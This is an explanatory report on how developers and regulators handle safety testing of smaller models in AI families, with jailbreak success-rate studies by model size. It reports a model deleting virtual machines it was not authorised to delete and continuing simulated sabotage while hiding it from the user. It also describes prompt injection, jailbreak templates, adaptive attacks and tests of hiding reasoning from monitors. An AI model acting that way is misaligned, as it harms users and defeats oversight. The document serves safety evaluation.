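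If the rules cover the mid-sized model, its developer can use the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that it complies. The code's safety and security chapter sets lighter duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer makes this comparison separately for each risk, so a model might qualify for lighter duties on biological risks but not on cybersecurity risks.

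A new reference model must have gone through the full assessment, with its risks judged acceptable, and the EU's AI Office must have received the report. The sibling then has to meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the sibling could cause the harm.
- The sibling scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from small increases that don't materially raise the risk.
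- The developer knows of no difference in the sibling's design, capabilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that would be likely to increase the risk.

To rely on the rule, a developer needs benchmark results for both models and an account of how they differ, with a safety margin for measurement error. If the sibling qualifies, the developer doesn't have to use independent outside evaluators for that risk, but it still has to evaluate the model itself.

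OpenAI can also skip some updates to the reports on its most capable models. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May, sets out how the company meets EU and Californian law. The framework commits OpenAI to deciding every six months whether to update the reports, but OpenAI won't consider an update necessary if a model is similarly safe or safer. OpenAI may also run "lighter-touch" evaluations from time to time, for instance when it releases an updated model, in addition to the automated tests that every model the document covers must take before release. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach.

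The European rule is in one way broader than OpenAI's footnote, because a dangerous flagship can serve as the reference if its safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable. It is also stricter, because the developer must consider the sibling's safeguards and tendencies as well as its abilities. A sibling without some of the flagship's filters might therefore not qualify. But the last condition covers only differences the developer knows about, and a developer that has never tried to jailbreak the sibling may not know of any.

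### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines a frontier model as one trained with computing power "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". Its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and then follow it. The Act doesn't prescribe a particular adversarial test, even for the flagship, so the testing required depends largely on what the developer has promised.

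The law has no separate rule for distilled models, but a model's computing total includes later fine-tuning and "other material modifications" to an earlier model. The total for a fine-tuned version of the flagship therefore includes the flagship's 2.1 × 10^26 operations, so that version is still a frontier model however little fine-tuning was done.

Both distilled siblings appear to fall outside the requirements if the developer trained them as new networks. Even with the teacher's computing for distillation added, the small one reaches only about 3% of the threshold. If the developer had instead pruned the flagship to 8 billion parameters and trained it further, as Mistral did with its own parent model, a regulator could reasonably call the result a material modification, and the flagship's computing would count towards the threshold. Of two models with the same size and ability, one could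 therefore be above the threshold and the other below it because of how their developer made them.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the state legislature passed in 2025 would have treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too, if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's, including the $500 million revenue threshold. The 2025 clause is therefore useful as an example of how a legislature could cover distilled models, but it is weaker evidence of what developers must do in 2027.

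That clause probably wouldn't have covered the small sibling anyway. If a processor costs $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the sibling's own training would cost about $200,000. Adding the teacher's work brings the total to $4.4 million, still under the limit. Training on 4 trillion tokens instead of 3 trillion would raise the total to about $5.8 million, which would put the sibling over the limit if the teacher's work counted. A cost limit covers distilled models that the 10^26 threshold misses, but people can dispute which costs count.

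### Should smaller models be exempt?

The best argument for these exemptions is that compulsory testing takes up the time of people who could be doing more useful tests. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy required a comprehensive assessment every three months. Anthropic found that such frequent evaluations left its teams less time for more thorough testing and better methods, and in 2024 it extended the interval to six months. If each of the nine Ministral 3 models needed a full expert assessment, Mistral would need nine times as much specialist time as for one model, or would have to make each assessment much shallower.

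A threshold based on computing power is also easy to apply, because a developer can estimate the number of operations before training begins but may not know what the model can do until much later. This matters most for small companies and universities, which may have no safety staff. Anthropic recommends that any future system of outside oversight accept one analysis for a broad category of models and spare smaller developers unnecessary work.

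But exempting small developers is different from exempting small models. California's revenue threshold already spares small companies the heaviest duties. In the example, the company that avoids testing its smaller model earns more than $500 million a year and can afford some automated tests. Protecting start-ups does not justify exempting that company's smaller models.

Training compute is also a poor guide to what a distilled model can do, because the model learns from a parent model whose training compute may not count toward its own total. Even the smallest Ministral model beat its parent at text-only mathematics. Developers have a commercial reason to keep improving distillation, since it gives customers more ability for less money. As distillation improves, a fixed compute threshold will miss increasingly capable models.

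The rules also don't cover most everyday failures. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework concerns harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The document OpenAI wrote for EU and Californian law sets a much lower threshold, which includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A small model that gives dangerous advice to people in distress might never cause harm near either threshold, even if millions of people use it. Developers do test for such failures, but these frameworks don't require it.

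The case for exempting small models from a full expert assessment is therefore fairly strong when they are clearly weaker than a well-tested flagship, but the case for exempting them from all adversarial testing is much weaker. An automated attack on the finished product costs little and can reveal missing or broken safeguards that a capability score can't. The EU's comparison rule comes closest to requiring that information, but it normally doesn't apply to a sibling model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations.

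## Which models in a family have developers tested, and how?

Developers usually run automated benchmarks on every model in a family, but most of the expert testing they publish concerns the flagship. The GPT-5.6 system cards of July and August 2026 show this in the most detail. OpenAI rated Sol, Terra and Luna High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, although it had examined Sol far more closely than the other two.

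### Tests on all three GPT-5.6 models

OpenAI bases its standard content tests on real conversations in which earlier models answered badly. It ran these tests on all three models without the product's filters, to see whether the models themselves would produce forbidden material on subjects such as violence, hate and self-harm. It also tested all three models with harmful combinations of text and images, and checked whether they asked for confirmation before making a payment or sending an important message.

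Sol, Terra and Luna scored similarly on most tests. On requests involving violent crime, for example, 93.4% of Sol's answers were acceptable, compared with 95.2% of Terra's and 94.0% of Luna's. The models differed more on the tests below, where a higher score is better.

| Test | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting instructions hidden in search and tool results | 0.910 | 0.946 | 0.897 |
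| Avoiding forbidden gore | 0.708 | 0.600 | 0.585 |
| Long simulated conversations about self-harm | 0.856 | 0.947 | 0.905 |
| Not overwriting a user's work | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Not overwriting it and also finishing the task | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Questions from clinicians, out of 100, adjusted for length | 60.5 | 57.7 | 55.7 |

The three models rank differently from test to test. Sol was the best at protecting a user's work but the worst in the conversations about self-harm, where 14.4% of its replies broke OpenAI's policies, compared with 5.3% of Terra's. If OpenAI had tested only Sol and assumed the smaller models would perform similarly, it would have overestimated their failure rate on self-harm and underestimated it on gore.

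The top row of the table shows results for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. These attacks succeeded against Luna in 10.3% of cases, nearly twice as often as against Terra. Luna and Sol differ by only 1.3 percentage points, and OpenAI doesn't give the number of attacks. If the attacks were independent, reliably distinguishing Luna from Sol would take about 4,000 per model, while distinguishing Sol from Terra would take only about 400. All three models scored at least 0.999 on an easier version of the test, which used attacks through connected applications.

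Both versions use attacks that OpenAI already knew about. In August it added a test with GPT-Red, a model it had trained to invent new attacks by practising against other models. OpenAI ran GPT-Red against the GPT-5.6 models in two situations. In one, a user tries to override the instructions of the company running the service. In the other, a tool's output tries to divert the model from the user's request. The attacker controls only one message in each case, so the test doesn't cover an attacker who builds pressure over a long conversation.

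OpenAI also tested the whole family for the High level of dangerous capability. All three models took the four biology tests, the capture-the-flag exercises and CVE-Bench, in which a model has to find and exploit flaws in a web application without seeing its source code. OpenAI ran 34 of CVE-Bench's 40 problems because it had technical trouble with the others.

OpenAI then compared the models on three harder cybersecurity benchmarks, including the 869 exploit-writing challenges. Luna performed about as well as GPT-5.4 on these, and Terra about as well as GPT-5.5. OpenAI had already treated both older models as High, so it would have been hard to justify rating Luna lower just because it was small and cheap.

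### Tests that OpenAI reported only for Sol

The content benchmarks use unusually difficult conversations, so they don't show how often a model will fail in ordinary use. To estimate that, OpenAI simulates a model's release. It takes past conversations between users and GPT-5.5, removes the final answer, has the new model write a replacement, and labels that replacement automatically. It uses only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

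For Sol, the simulation predicted about 8.6 violations of the harassment policy per 100,000 conversation turns. A sample of 1,000 turns would probably contain none, so measuring a rate this low requires a very large sample. The simulation also predicted that forbidden sexual content would rise from 0.05% of turns with GPT-5.5 to 0.07% with Sol, and that unacceptable answers about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. To check the method, OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 itself and compared the results with what had actually happened, finding that the predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.2.

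OpenAI ran this forecast only on Sol, explaining that it is still extending the method. That is reasonable for a new technique, but omitting the smaller models matters because they also handle ordinary conversations. A forecast for Luna should be one of the less expensive gaps to fill, since the work is mostly automatic and Luna is the cheapest of the three models to run.

OpenAI also simulated Sol's work as a coding agent inside the company. A second model simulated the software tools, using a copy of the code as it stood at the time. A judge choosing between a real session and a simulated one picked the simulated one 42% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart. Sol rarely took actions that were seriously unwanted, but it did so more often than GPT-5.5. In one real case, a user had authorised it to delete three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it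 deleted three others without asking.

OpenAI suspects that Sol's greater persistence at high reasoning effort is partly to blame. Luna might be safer if it gives up sooner, or more dangerous if it is more careless. In the overwriting test in the table, the closest comparison available, Luna failed to protect the user's work 27% of the time, compared with 17% for Sol. But that test measures care with files and is weak evidence about persistence. Since OpenAI suggests using Luna to write and test code that Sol has planned, it would be useful to run the coding simulation on Luna too.

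Sol was also the only model in OpenAI's tests of whether a monitor can detect bad behaviour by reading a model's reasoning. In a related test, OpenAI told models to control how they reasoned, for example by avoiding certain words. A model that can do this might be able to hide its intentions from a monitor. Sol succeeded in 1.3% of cases when its reasoning was about 5,000 tokens long, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5. Terra's ability was as low as that of earlier models. OpenAI didn't run this test on Luna and doesn't say why.

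OpenAI rated all three models below High on AI self-improvement, the third danger in its framework. Its tests included finding the causes of 41 real bugs that had taken its researchers hours or days to fix. OpenAI's written findings discuss Sol and Terra but not Luna. This omission seems less serious because the rating depends on how capable a model is, and Luna was the weakest of the three on every shorter cybersecurity test.

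### The tests for the Critical level

In cybersecurity, OpenAI reports the days-long search for software flaws only for Sol, and extends the result to the other two models because they scored lower on simpler tests. But it says in its summary that neither Sol nor Terra could carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets, so Terra may have been tested more than the detailed account describes.

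OpenAI reports three biology tests for the Critical level, with results for Sol but not for Terra or Luna. It concludes that none of the three models reaches Critical, but doesn't explain why Sol's results are enough. The reader has to assume that the smaller models would have done no better.

That assumption is less safe here than in cybersecurity. In one test, a model must pick which one of five proteins will bind to its target. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 3.5% of cases, GPT-5.5 in 0.4%, and GPT-5.5 Pro, a more expensive version, in none. Sol succeeded in 7.6%. On a test of designing DNA sequences, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 16.5% and Sol 13.7%. A newer or more expensive model evidently doesn't always do better on these tasks, so Terra might outscore Sol on one of them.

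The distance from the thresholds on the protein and DNA tests supports OpenAI's conclusion. Terra would have to do about four times as well as Sol to reach the 30% threshold on the protein test, and more than six times as well to reach the 90% threshold on the DNA test. The result for virus shells was much closer to its threshold, so a direct result for Terra would be useful on that test.

### What outside organisations tested

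Five outside organisations evaluated GPT-5.6's abilities or tendencies before its release. OpenAI reports their results only for Sol. The table gives one result from each organisation.

| Organisation | Subject | Result for Sol |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Biology | 68.3% on a test of advanced biology, compared with 59.7% for GPT-5.5 |
| Irregular | Cyberattacks | Solved 7 of 11 long attack scenarios |
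| UK AI Security Institute | Cyberattacks, sabotage and monitoring | Completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in 7 of 10 attempts |
| METR | Automated AI research | Judged unable to automate AI research fully |
| Apollo Research | Deception and scheming | Mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in 16% of samples |

Most of these tests would be hard to repeat on three models at short notice. SecureBio examined two early versions of Sol and a version without its usual restrictions, and its staff assessed a long scientific task by hand. The UK institute placed Sol in situations where an AI research assistant had already begun to sabotage safety work. Sol continued the sabotage about 1% of the time, and in 76% of those cases it hid this from the user. Researchers need many runs to find such rare behaviour and must read the results carefully to interpret it.

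Concentrating this work on Sol makes sense for capability tests, because a flagship can set an upper limit for the rest of the family. It makes less sense for tests of sabotage and deception. The UK institute found little evidence of deliberate sabotage by Sol, but there is no strong reason to expect exactly the same tendencies in Luna. The results OpenAI published also include no outside check of its claim that Luna is the least capable of the three.

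### Which model did the jailbreakers attack?

The largest effort in the July card is the 700,000-GPU-hour search for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI describes the target only as "our model and safeguards". It compares the best attack's results with Sol's normal performance, so Sol was probably the main target. OpenAI doesn't say whether it tried any of the attacks on Terra or Luna.

OpenAI also doesn't say which model the four private red-teaming organisations attacked when they searched for jailbreaks. It gave them a special connection that behaved like the finished product, and counted a jailbreak as universal only if it worked on several examples. OpenAI fixed everything they found before launch. The UK institute also tested the safeguards, and in describing that work OpenAI promises further testing of "this model" without naming it.

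The choice of model matters a great deal in these tests because Luna lacks the classifiers that read the internal activity of Sol and Terra. OpenAI reports a single set of detection rates for the whole monitoring system. If it measured them with those classifiers running, Luna's rates can only be the same or lower, because fewer of its conversations would get a second check. OpenAI also reports that its safeguards caught 93.5% of important prompts in an early test based on new biological threats, again without naming a model. Separate figures for Luna would show how much protection the missing classifiers provide.

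OpenAI tests the models' own resistance to jailbreaks, without the filters. An automated attacker uses strategies from earlier red-teaming and adapts them over several turns. In July, OpenAI's written conclusion mentioned only Sol, which it found comparable to recent models. In August, it concluded the same about Sol and Luna. It calls these results "directional rather than definitive" because it is still changing the test.

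### The August update: Luna becomes the free model

OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) confirmed that Luna would become the default model for people on the Free and Go plans. These users would also get unlimited text chats, subject to limits on abuse, and a "Think" button that lets Luna reason for longer. OpenAI did not release a new Terra.

Luna's safeguards matter more now that an attacker can make repeated attempts without paying, because even a jailbreak with a low success rate may be worth trying. OpenAI ran its August safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, so the results don't cover what happens when a free user presses the Think button.

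OpenAI tested the new Luna directly on many everyday risks, including forbidden content, long conversations about mental health, medical answers and factual errors. It also ran a new set of tests for users under 18. On difficult medical, legal and financial questions, Luna made over 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant, an earlier default model. Automated testing covered Luna fairly broadly, though specialists had spent more of their time on Sol.

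Prompt injection is an exception. OpenAI says that Sol and Luna both performed as well as earlier models, but its results table includes Sol but not Luna. The table also covers only the easier test, with connected applications, on which Sol scored 1.000. It omits the harder test, with search and tool results, on which the July version of Luna had scored lowest of the three. OpenAI may well have tested the new Luna and omitted the column by mistake, but readers have no figure to check. Since free users can search the web through ChatGPT, the harder test would have been more useful to publish.

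The cybersecurity results are more complete. OpenAI tested both models on simulated attacks on computer networks, counting a scenario as passed if the model succeeded at least once in 16 tries. Sol has results for only 12 of the 13 scenarios and passed 10 of them. Luna passed 7 of the same 12, and 8 of all 13. Luna fell below the High threshold on CVE-Bench but exceeded it on the capture-the-flag exercises, and OpenAI kept Luna's High rating as a precaution.

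OpenAI relied on a chain of comparisons to rule out Critical for the August Luna. It tested a nearly finished version and said that it added no training meant to improve cyberattack skills between that version and the final one. It judged the tested version similar to the July Luna. It had cleared the July Luna because that model was weaker than the July Sol, the only model with a detailed result from the days-long test. Each step is plausible, and Luna's failures in the network scenarios support the conclusion. But small errors can add up along the chain, so a developer that keeps updating a cheap model should occasionally repeat the most demanding test instead of adding another comparison.

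In biology, OpenAI repeated two of the three Critical-level tests and again published results only for Sol. It skipped the third, the virus-shell test, because the verdict depends on a majority of the three and Sol was already below the threshold on two. This saved testing time, but Sol had come closest to the threshold on the skipped test.

OpenAI ran none of the self-improvement tests in August. It says this is because the new Sol had similar abilities to the July version, which was below High. OpenAI doesn't mention Luna in that explanation, though it also rates Luna below High.

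### From GPT-5.6 to GPT-6

OpenAI appears to have extended some of its alignment testing to the smaller models after July. Help Net Security's *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did better than their GPT-5.6 counterparts in these tests, which implies that OpenAI had results for the earlier Luna too. Some of the tests checked for false claims about coding work. OpenAI chose tasks likely to provoke dishonesty, so the failure rates don't show how often the models mislead people in normal use.

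GPT-6 Sol and Luna are siblings of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI describes as its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI says in *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* that it trained them with methods similar to Astra's. They are therefore more likely to share some of Astra's behaviour, good and bad, but the similarity doesn't establish which of Astra's test results apply to them.

OpenAI has since published more on both smaller models. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update from 7 October, has sections on jailbreaks, prompt injection, mental health, whether the models obey restrictions, and whether they deceive users. OpenAI added the results for GPT-6.1 Terra to the flagship's documentation instead. *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers many of the same subjects and includes a test of whether Terra uses a forbidden shortcut that OpenAI planted in a difficult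 hacking task.

### Open models from OpenAI and Meta

In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, named for their approximate sizes in billions of parameters. In its model card for the pair, OpenAI reported automated tests of both models for forbidden content and jailbreaks.

OpenAI also tested what an attacker could do by retraining a model. It trained the 120b to stop refusing and to perform as well as possible on dangerous tasks in biology and cybersecurity. The retrained model still didn't reach High in either field. This gives some assurance about the 20b too, provided that retraining doesn't help the smaller model more. But OpenAI didn't run this test on the 20b, which more people are able to retrain. The 20b can run on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, whereas the 120b needs a specialist processor with about 80.

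Meta once treated each size as needing its own red-teaming. In July 2023, it released Llama 2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters but held back one with 34 billion because, according to the accompanying paper, it hadn't had enough time to red-team that model. Meta had already tested a smaller and a larger model in the family, but evidently didn't think those results were enough to justify releasing the one in between.

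Meta's red-teamers also worked on the smallest Llama 2 model. At first they found an average of 1.8 prompts per person per hour that made it break the rules. After several rounds of testing and further training, the average fell to 0.45. Few developers have published such a direct measure of improvement for a sibling model.

By September 2024 Meta was relying more on tests of its largest models. It had tested whether the 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 could help people plan chemical or biological attacks, and had studied cyberattacks with the 405-billion version. When it released Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, Meta said that these results also applied to them because they were smaller and less capable. The large difference in size makes this one of the safest uses of the capability bound, but the bound doesn't show whether the small models refuse harmful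 requests.

### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic has sometimes run expensive tests on more than one model in a family. It ran a trial of Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, both released in May 2025, in which people tried to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, with or without a model's help. Both models helped, but Opus 4 helped more. Anthropic released Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards and Sonnet 4 under the less strict Level 2. Because it had tested both models, it had direct evidence for treating them differently.

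In October 2025 Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5, its small model, under Level 2, while the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 were under Level 3. Anthropic based Haiku's level on tests of Haiku itself. Haiku showed less misaligned behaviour than either larger model in Anthropic's automated assessment. All three releases predate Anthropic's current policy of periodic risk reports.

Google relies mainly on other models' results to judge severe dangers in its Flash models. But it also has specialists red-team the Flash models by hand, and it reports this kind of testing for small models more clearly than the developers of the other recent families covered here.

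### The record by family

The table brings these cases together. "Flagship only" means that the developer reported no separate result for at least one smaller model.

| Family | Tested on every size | Flagship only | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Forbidden content, prompt injection, health, refusals, High-level biology and cybersecurity | Simulated release, monitoring of reasoning, Critical-level tests, evaluations by five outside organisations | Simulation: OpenAI is still extending the method. Critical cybersecurity: smaller models did worse on simpler tests. Others: none |
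| GPT-5.6, August 2026 (Sol and Luna) | Forbidden content, safety for teenagers, jailbreaks, health, factual errors, simulated network attacks | Prompt-injection score, Critical-level biology | None for Luna's missing results |
| gpt-oss, 2025 | Forbidden content, jailbreaks | Retraining for dangerous tasks | None specific to the 20b; its smaller size supports the inference |
| Claude 4, May 2025 (Opus and Sonnet) | Trial on planning for biological weapons | No major gap in the biological trial | Not needed |
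| Gemini 3 and 3.5 Flash | Automated content tests, specialist red-teaming | Full tests for most critical capabilities, run on Pro | Flash is less capable, or shows no material increase |
| Llama 2, 2023 | Red-teaming of each released size | None; Meta held back the 34-billion model | Too little time to red-team it |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2, 2024 | General safety testing | Tests of help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, run on the larger 3.1 models | The 1- and 3-billion models are smaller and less capable |

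## Are smaller models easier to break?

Ready-made jailbreaks usually work more often on small models than on much larger models from the same family. The pattern is less reliable when the models are closer in size or when an attacker adapts the attack to each one, and for some failures the larger model does worse. A developer can't tell from size alone whether another model in the family will resist attack as well as the flagship.

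### The first comparisons

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes an early experiment Anthropic ran on its own models, which had 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. In it, 324 crowdworkers in the United States made 38,961 attempts to get harmful replies.

Each size came in four versions. The plain version was given one example conversation before it answered, and the prompted version was given 14 that showed helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The third version generated 16 answers and showed the tester only the two that a separate scoring model rated least harmful. The fourth was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to generate answers that the scoring model would rate highly.

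The testers didn't know which version they were attacking. Most conversations lasted one to four turns, and the testers then rated their own success from 0 to 4. The researchers also used the scoring model to find the most harmful reply in each conversation.

Judged by those worst replies, the RLHF models became harder to break as they grew, while size made little difference to the other three versions. But the testers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size for any version. One possible reason is that the researchers had trained the RLHF models to get high scores from the scoring model, and a larger model may be better at that without seeming much safer to a person. The testers' ratings were also noisy, and reviewers who reread 1,000 of the conversations often disagreed about which attacks had succeeded.

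The safety method mattered more than size. The models that chose from 16 answers were the hardest to break overall, though often because they avoided the subject.

In 2024 Mazeika, Phan and colleagues published HarmBench, a shared set of harmful requests for comparing attacks and models. According to Pal's *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional* (2026), they tested families of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and found no link between size and robustness within a family. They argued that training data and methods matter more. But most of their models had at least 7 billion parameters, so we can infer little from the result about the smallest models in a family.

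### Ready-made jailbreaks

Pal, an independent researcher, tested twelve models ranging from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. Pal first gave each model 400 plainly harmful requests, divided equally among five subjects: cybercrime, misinformation, fraud, harassment, and topics close to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Pal then gave each model the same requests inside jailbreak templates that others had published. A template is a fixed text, such as a role-playing scenario, into which an attacker can insert any request.

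The table shows attack success rates for the two families that Pal tested at three sizes. The last column is a check on the judge, explained in the next part of this section.

| Model | Plain request | With a template | With a template, minus unclear replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 11.8% | 70.8% | 39.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 8.8% | 51.2% | 38.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 1.8% | 12.6% | 11.2% |
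| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 16.0% | 65.6% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 10.6% | 53.8% | 36.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 3.4% | 17.4% | 15.3% |

In both families, attacks succeeded less often as the models got larger. With 400 requests, each rate has a margin of error of up to 5 percentage points, which is far too small to explain a fall from 70.8% to 12.6%.

It is harder to say whether templates weaken small models more than large ones, because the answer depends on how the increase is measured. The smallest Qwen model looks far more sensitive in percentage points, since its rate rose by 59.0 points and the largest model's by 10.8. It looks slightly less sensitive in relative terms, since its rate grew sixfold and the largest model's sevenfold. Neither comparison is fair because the models started at different rates. A rate that starts at 11.8% can't grow more than about 8.5 times before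 it reaches 100%, while one that starts at 1.8% could grow more than 50 times.

Pal therefore compares odds, the chance that an attack succeeds divided by the chance that it fails. For the smallest Qwen model, the odds rose from 0.134 (0.118/0.882) to 2.42 (0.708/0.292), an 18-fold increase. For the largest, they rose from 0.018 (0.018/0.982) to 0.144 (0.126/0.874), about an 8-fold increase. Pal calls the natural logarithm of this increase the log-odds shift, which is 2.90 for the smallest model and 2.06 for the largest, and averages it across models.

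The shift was between 1.7 and 2.9 for all twelve models. It averaged 2.3 for the small models and 2.0 for the large ones, but judge error could explain that difference. If the judge missed 10% of real successes and marked 1% of failures as successes, correcting for those errors would make the two averages almost equal, because about half of the largest Qwen model's 1.8% success rate would be false positives. So templates seem to multiply the odds of success by a roughly similar amount at every size, and small models reach very high rates partly because they were weaker to begin with.

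The twelve models also ranked in almost the same order on plain requests as on the templates. A quick benchmark of plain requests may therefore show which model in a family is weakest, even though it badly underestimates how often that model will fail under attack.

Other research on small models has mostly found the same. Zhibo Wang and colleagues, cited by Pal, compared 63 small models and found that in one family, a model with 1.6 billion parameters was about four times easier to attack with direct requests than one with 12 billion. Sibo Yi and colleagues, also cited by Pal, found that most small models were weaker than large ones, and that safety was more closely related to size under jailbreaks than under direct requests. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that among even smaller models, average vulnerability fell from 0.784 at 150 million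 parameters to 0.491 at 1 billion, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The trend is weaker across different families. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), attacks succeeded 30.8% of the time against a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and 18.4% of the time against one with 8 billion. But they succeeded 62.0% of the time against a Mistral model with 7 billion. Larger models tended to be safer across the seven in the study, but with so few, the trend could easily be due to chance.

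### How much of the gap comes from measurement?

Pal's automated judge was least reliable on the models that failed most. One person reread about 80 replies from each model. Agreement between that person and the judge was 0.91 for the largest Qwen model and 0.71 for the smallest, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

The judge's false alarms would create a gap between small and large models only if they were more common on small ones. That is plausible, because a judge may count a confused reply as a success if it contains harmful fragments. Pal found that 31.1% of the smallest Qwen model's replies to templates were neither a clear refusal nor a clear answer, compared with 1.4% for the largest.

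To test how much this could matter, Pal subtracted every unclear reply from the number of successes. This probably overcorrects, because it assumes the judge had counted all of those replies as successes. The large models still did much better, but the Qwen models with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters had almost the same success rate, at 39.7% and 38.9%. Pal therefore provides good evidence that a 70-billion-parameter model resists templates better than a model a tenth of its size, but much weaker evidence that the smallest models are easier to break than 7-billion-parameter models.

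Pal also ran the small and large models differently. Those below 8 billion parameters ran locally with their weights quantised to 4 bits, while the larger ones ran on commercial services that may add their own filters. Research Pal cites suggests that 4-bit quantisation usually changes refusals only slightly. Pal didn't run the same model both ways, which would have checked directly whether the setup affected the results.

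The models also used different default settings for randomness. This seems less likely to explain the gap, because Chouldechova and colleagues found that temperature had little effect on single-try success, though they tested only one attack on one model. A more serious problem is that Pal's large Llama model comes from a different release than the two small ones, so differences in training may explain some of the gap. Pal did all this work alone at a hackathon and lists most of these limits himself.

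### Attacks that adapt to the target

An attacker with access to a model's weights can do better than reusing an old template by tailoring prompts to that model. *JailBound* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this for each open-weight model it tested. Another language model first wrote attack prompts for many combinations of harm, subject and style. An automated search then adjusted each prompt to make the target more likely to answer and less likely to refuse. The researchers converted the result back into ordinary text and sent it to the target.

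The table shows success rates for the stronger of their two search methods. "Peak" is the size at which attacks succeeded most often.

| Family | Smallest model | Peak | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 1 billion: 31.4% | 11 billion: 65.0% | 11 billion: 65.0% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion: 38.4% | 14 billion: 71.6% | 32 billion: 26.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.8 billion: 28.2% | 9 billion: 71.6% | 35 billion: 33.2% |
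| Gemma 3 | 1 billion: 24.4% | 12 billion: 65.4% | 27 billion: 37.4% |
| Vicuna | 7 billion: 54.0% | 33 billion: 63.0% | 33 billion: 63.0% |

The smallest model was never the easiest to break in its family. The attacks worked better as model size increased in the Llama and Vicuna families, and worked best on the middle-sized models in the other three.

This contradicts Pal's results on some of the same models. Between the Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, the attack success rate fell from 65.6% to 53.8% in Pal's test but rose from 31.4% to 44.6% in Wu and colleagues' test. Between the Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, it fell by about 20 percentage points in Pal's test and rose by about 19 in Wu and colleagues'.

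The two studies agree more about larger models. Pal found Qwen2.5 much safer at 72 billion parameters than at 7 billion, and Wu and colleagues found the same at 32 billion. Gemma and Qwen3.5 also became safer at their largest sizes. Vicuna didn't, and the Llama models in *JailBound* stop at 11 billion parameters, so they can't show whether attacks would succeed less often on larger ones.

Adapting the attack to each target seems the obvious explanation for the disagreement, and some evidence supports it. Pal cites Xiaodong Wu and colleagues, who ran an automated search for text that defeats refusals in models distilled from DeepSeek's. Their success rate rose from about 33% at 1.5 billion parameters to 55% at 32 billion.

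But adaptation can't be the whole explanation. Before the search began, Wu and colleagues sent the same starting prompts to every model, and even these succeeded more often on larger Llama models, from 12.4% at 1 billion parameters to 23.8% at 11 billion. So either the style of the prompts or the way the two studies scored the replies must matter too.

Wu and colleagues suggest that a model's capacity affects both how well it follows a complicated attack and how well it detects the harmful purpose. Medium-sized models could therefore be the easiest to break. A very small model may not understand the disguised request, a medium-sized one may understand it but miss its harmful purpose, and a large one may detect that purpose too. The researchers didn't test this idea. Future tests could put harmless requests inside the same prompts, because a model that can't answer those either is failing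 to follow the prompt rather than detecting harm.

Differences in scoring may also have contributed. The main judge in *JailBound* received the model's reply without the request, so it couldn't check whether the reply did what the attacker had asked. Pal's judge counted an attack as successful only if the model complied with the request. One judge could rate a rambling reply from a very small model as safe while the other counted it as a successful attack. Testing this would require running both judges on the same replies.

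### Training can outweigh size

Two models in Pal's study don't fit the size trend. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini has only 3.8 billion parameters, but templates succeeded against it 25.4% of the time, less than half the rate for the similar-sized Llama model. Mixtral, a 47-billion-parameter model from Mistral, failed 41.0% of the time, much more often than either of the 70-billion-class models.

Mixtral's result is less surprising given that it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, about 13 billion for Mixtral. By that measure it fits between the 7- and 70-billion-parameter models. But DeepSeek-V3 is also a mixture-of-experts model and failed only 12.0% of the time. Mixtral is the oldest model in the study, so weaker safety training is another possible reason. Pal cites a 2026 review by Feiyue Xu and colleagues, which found that newer frontier models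 resist jailbreaks far better than older ones and linked this to newer safety training and red-teaming.

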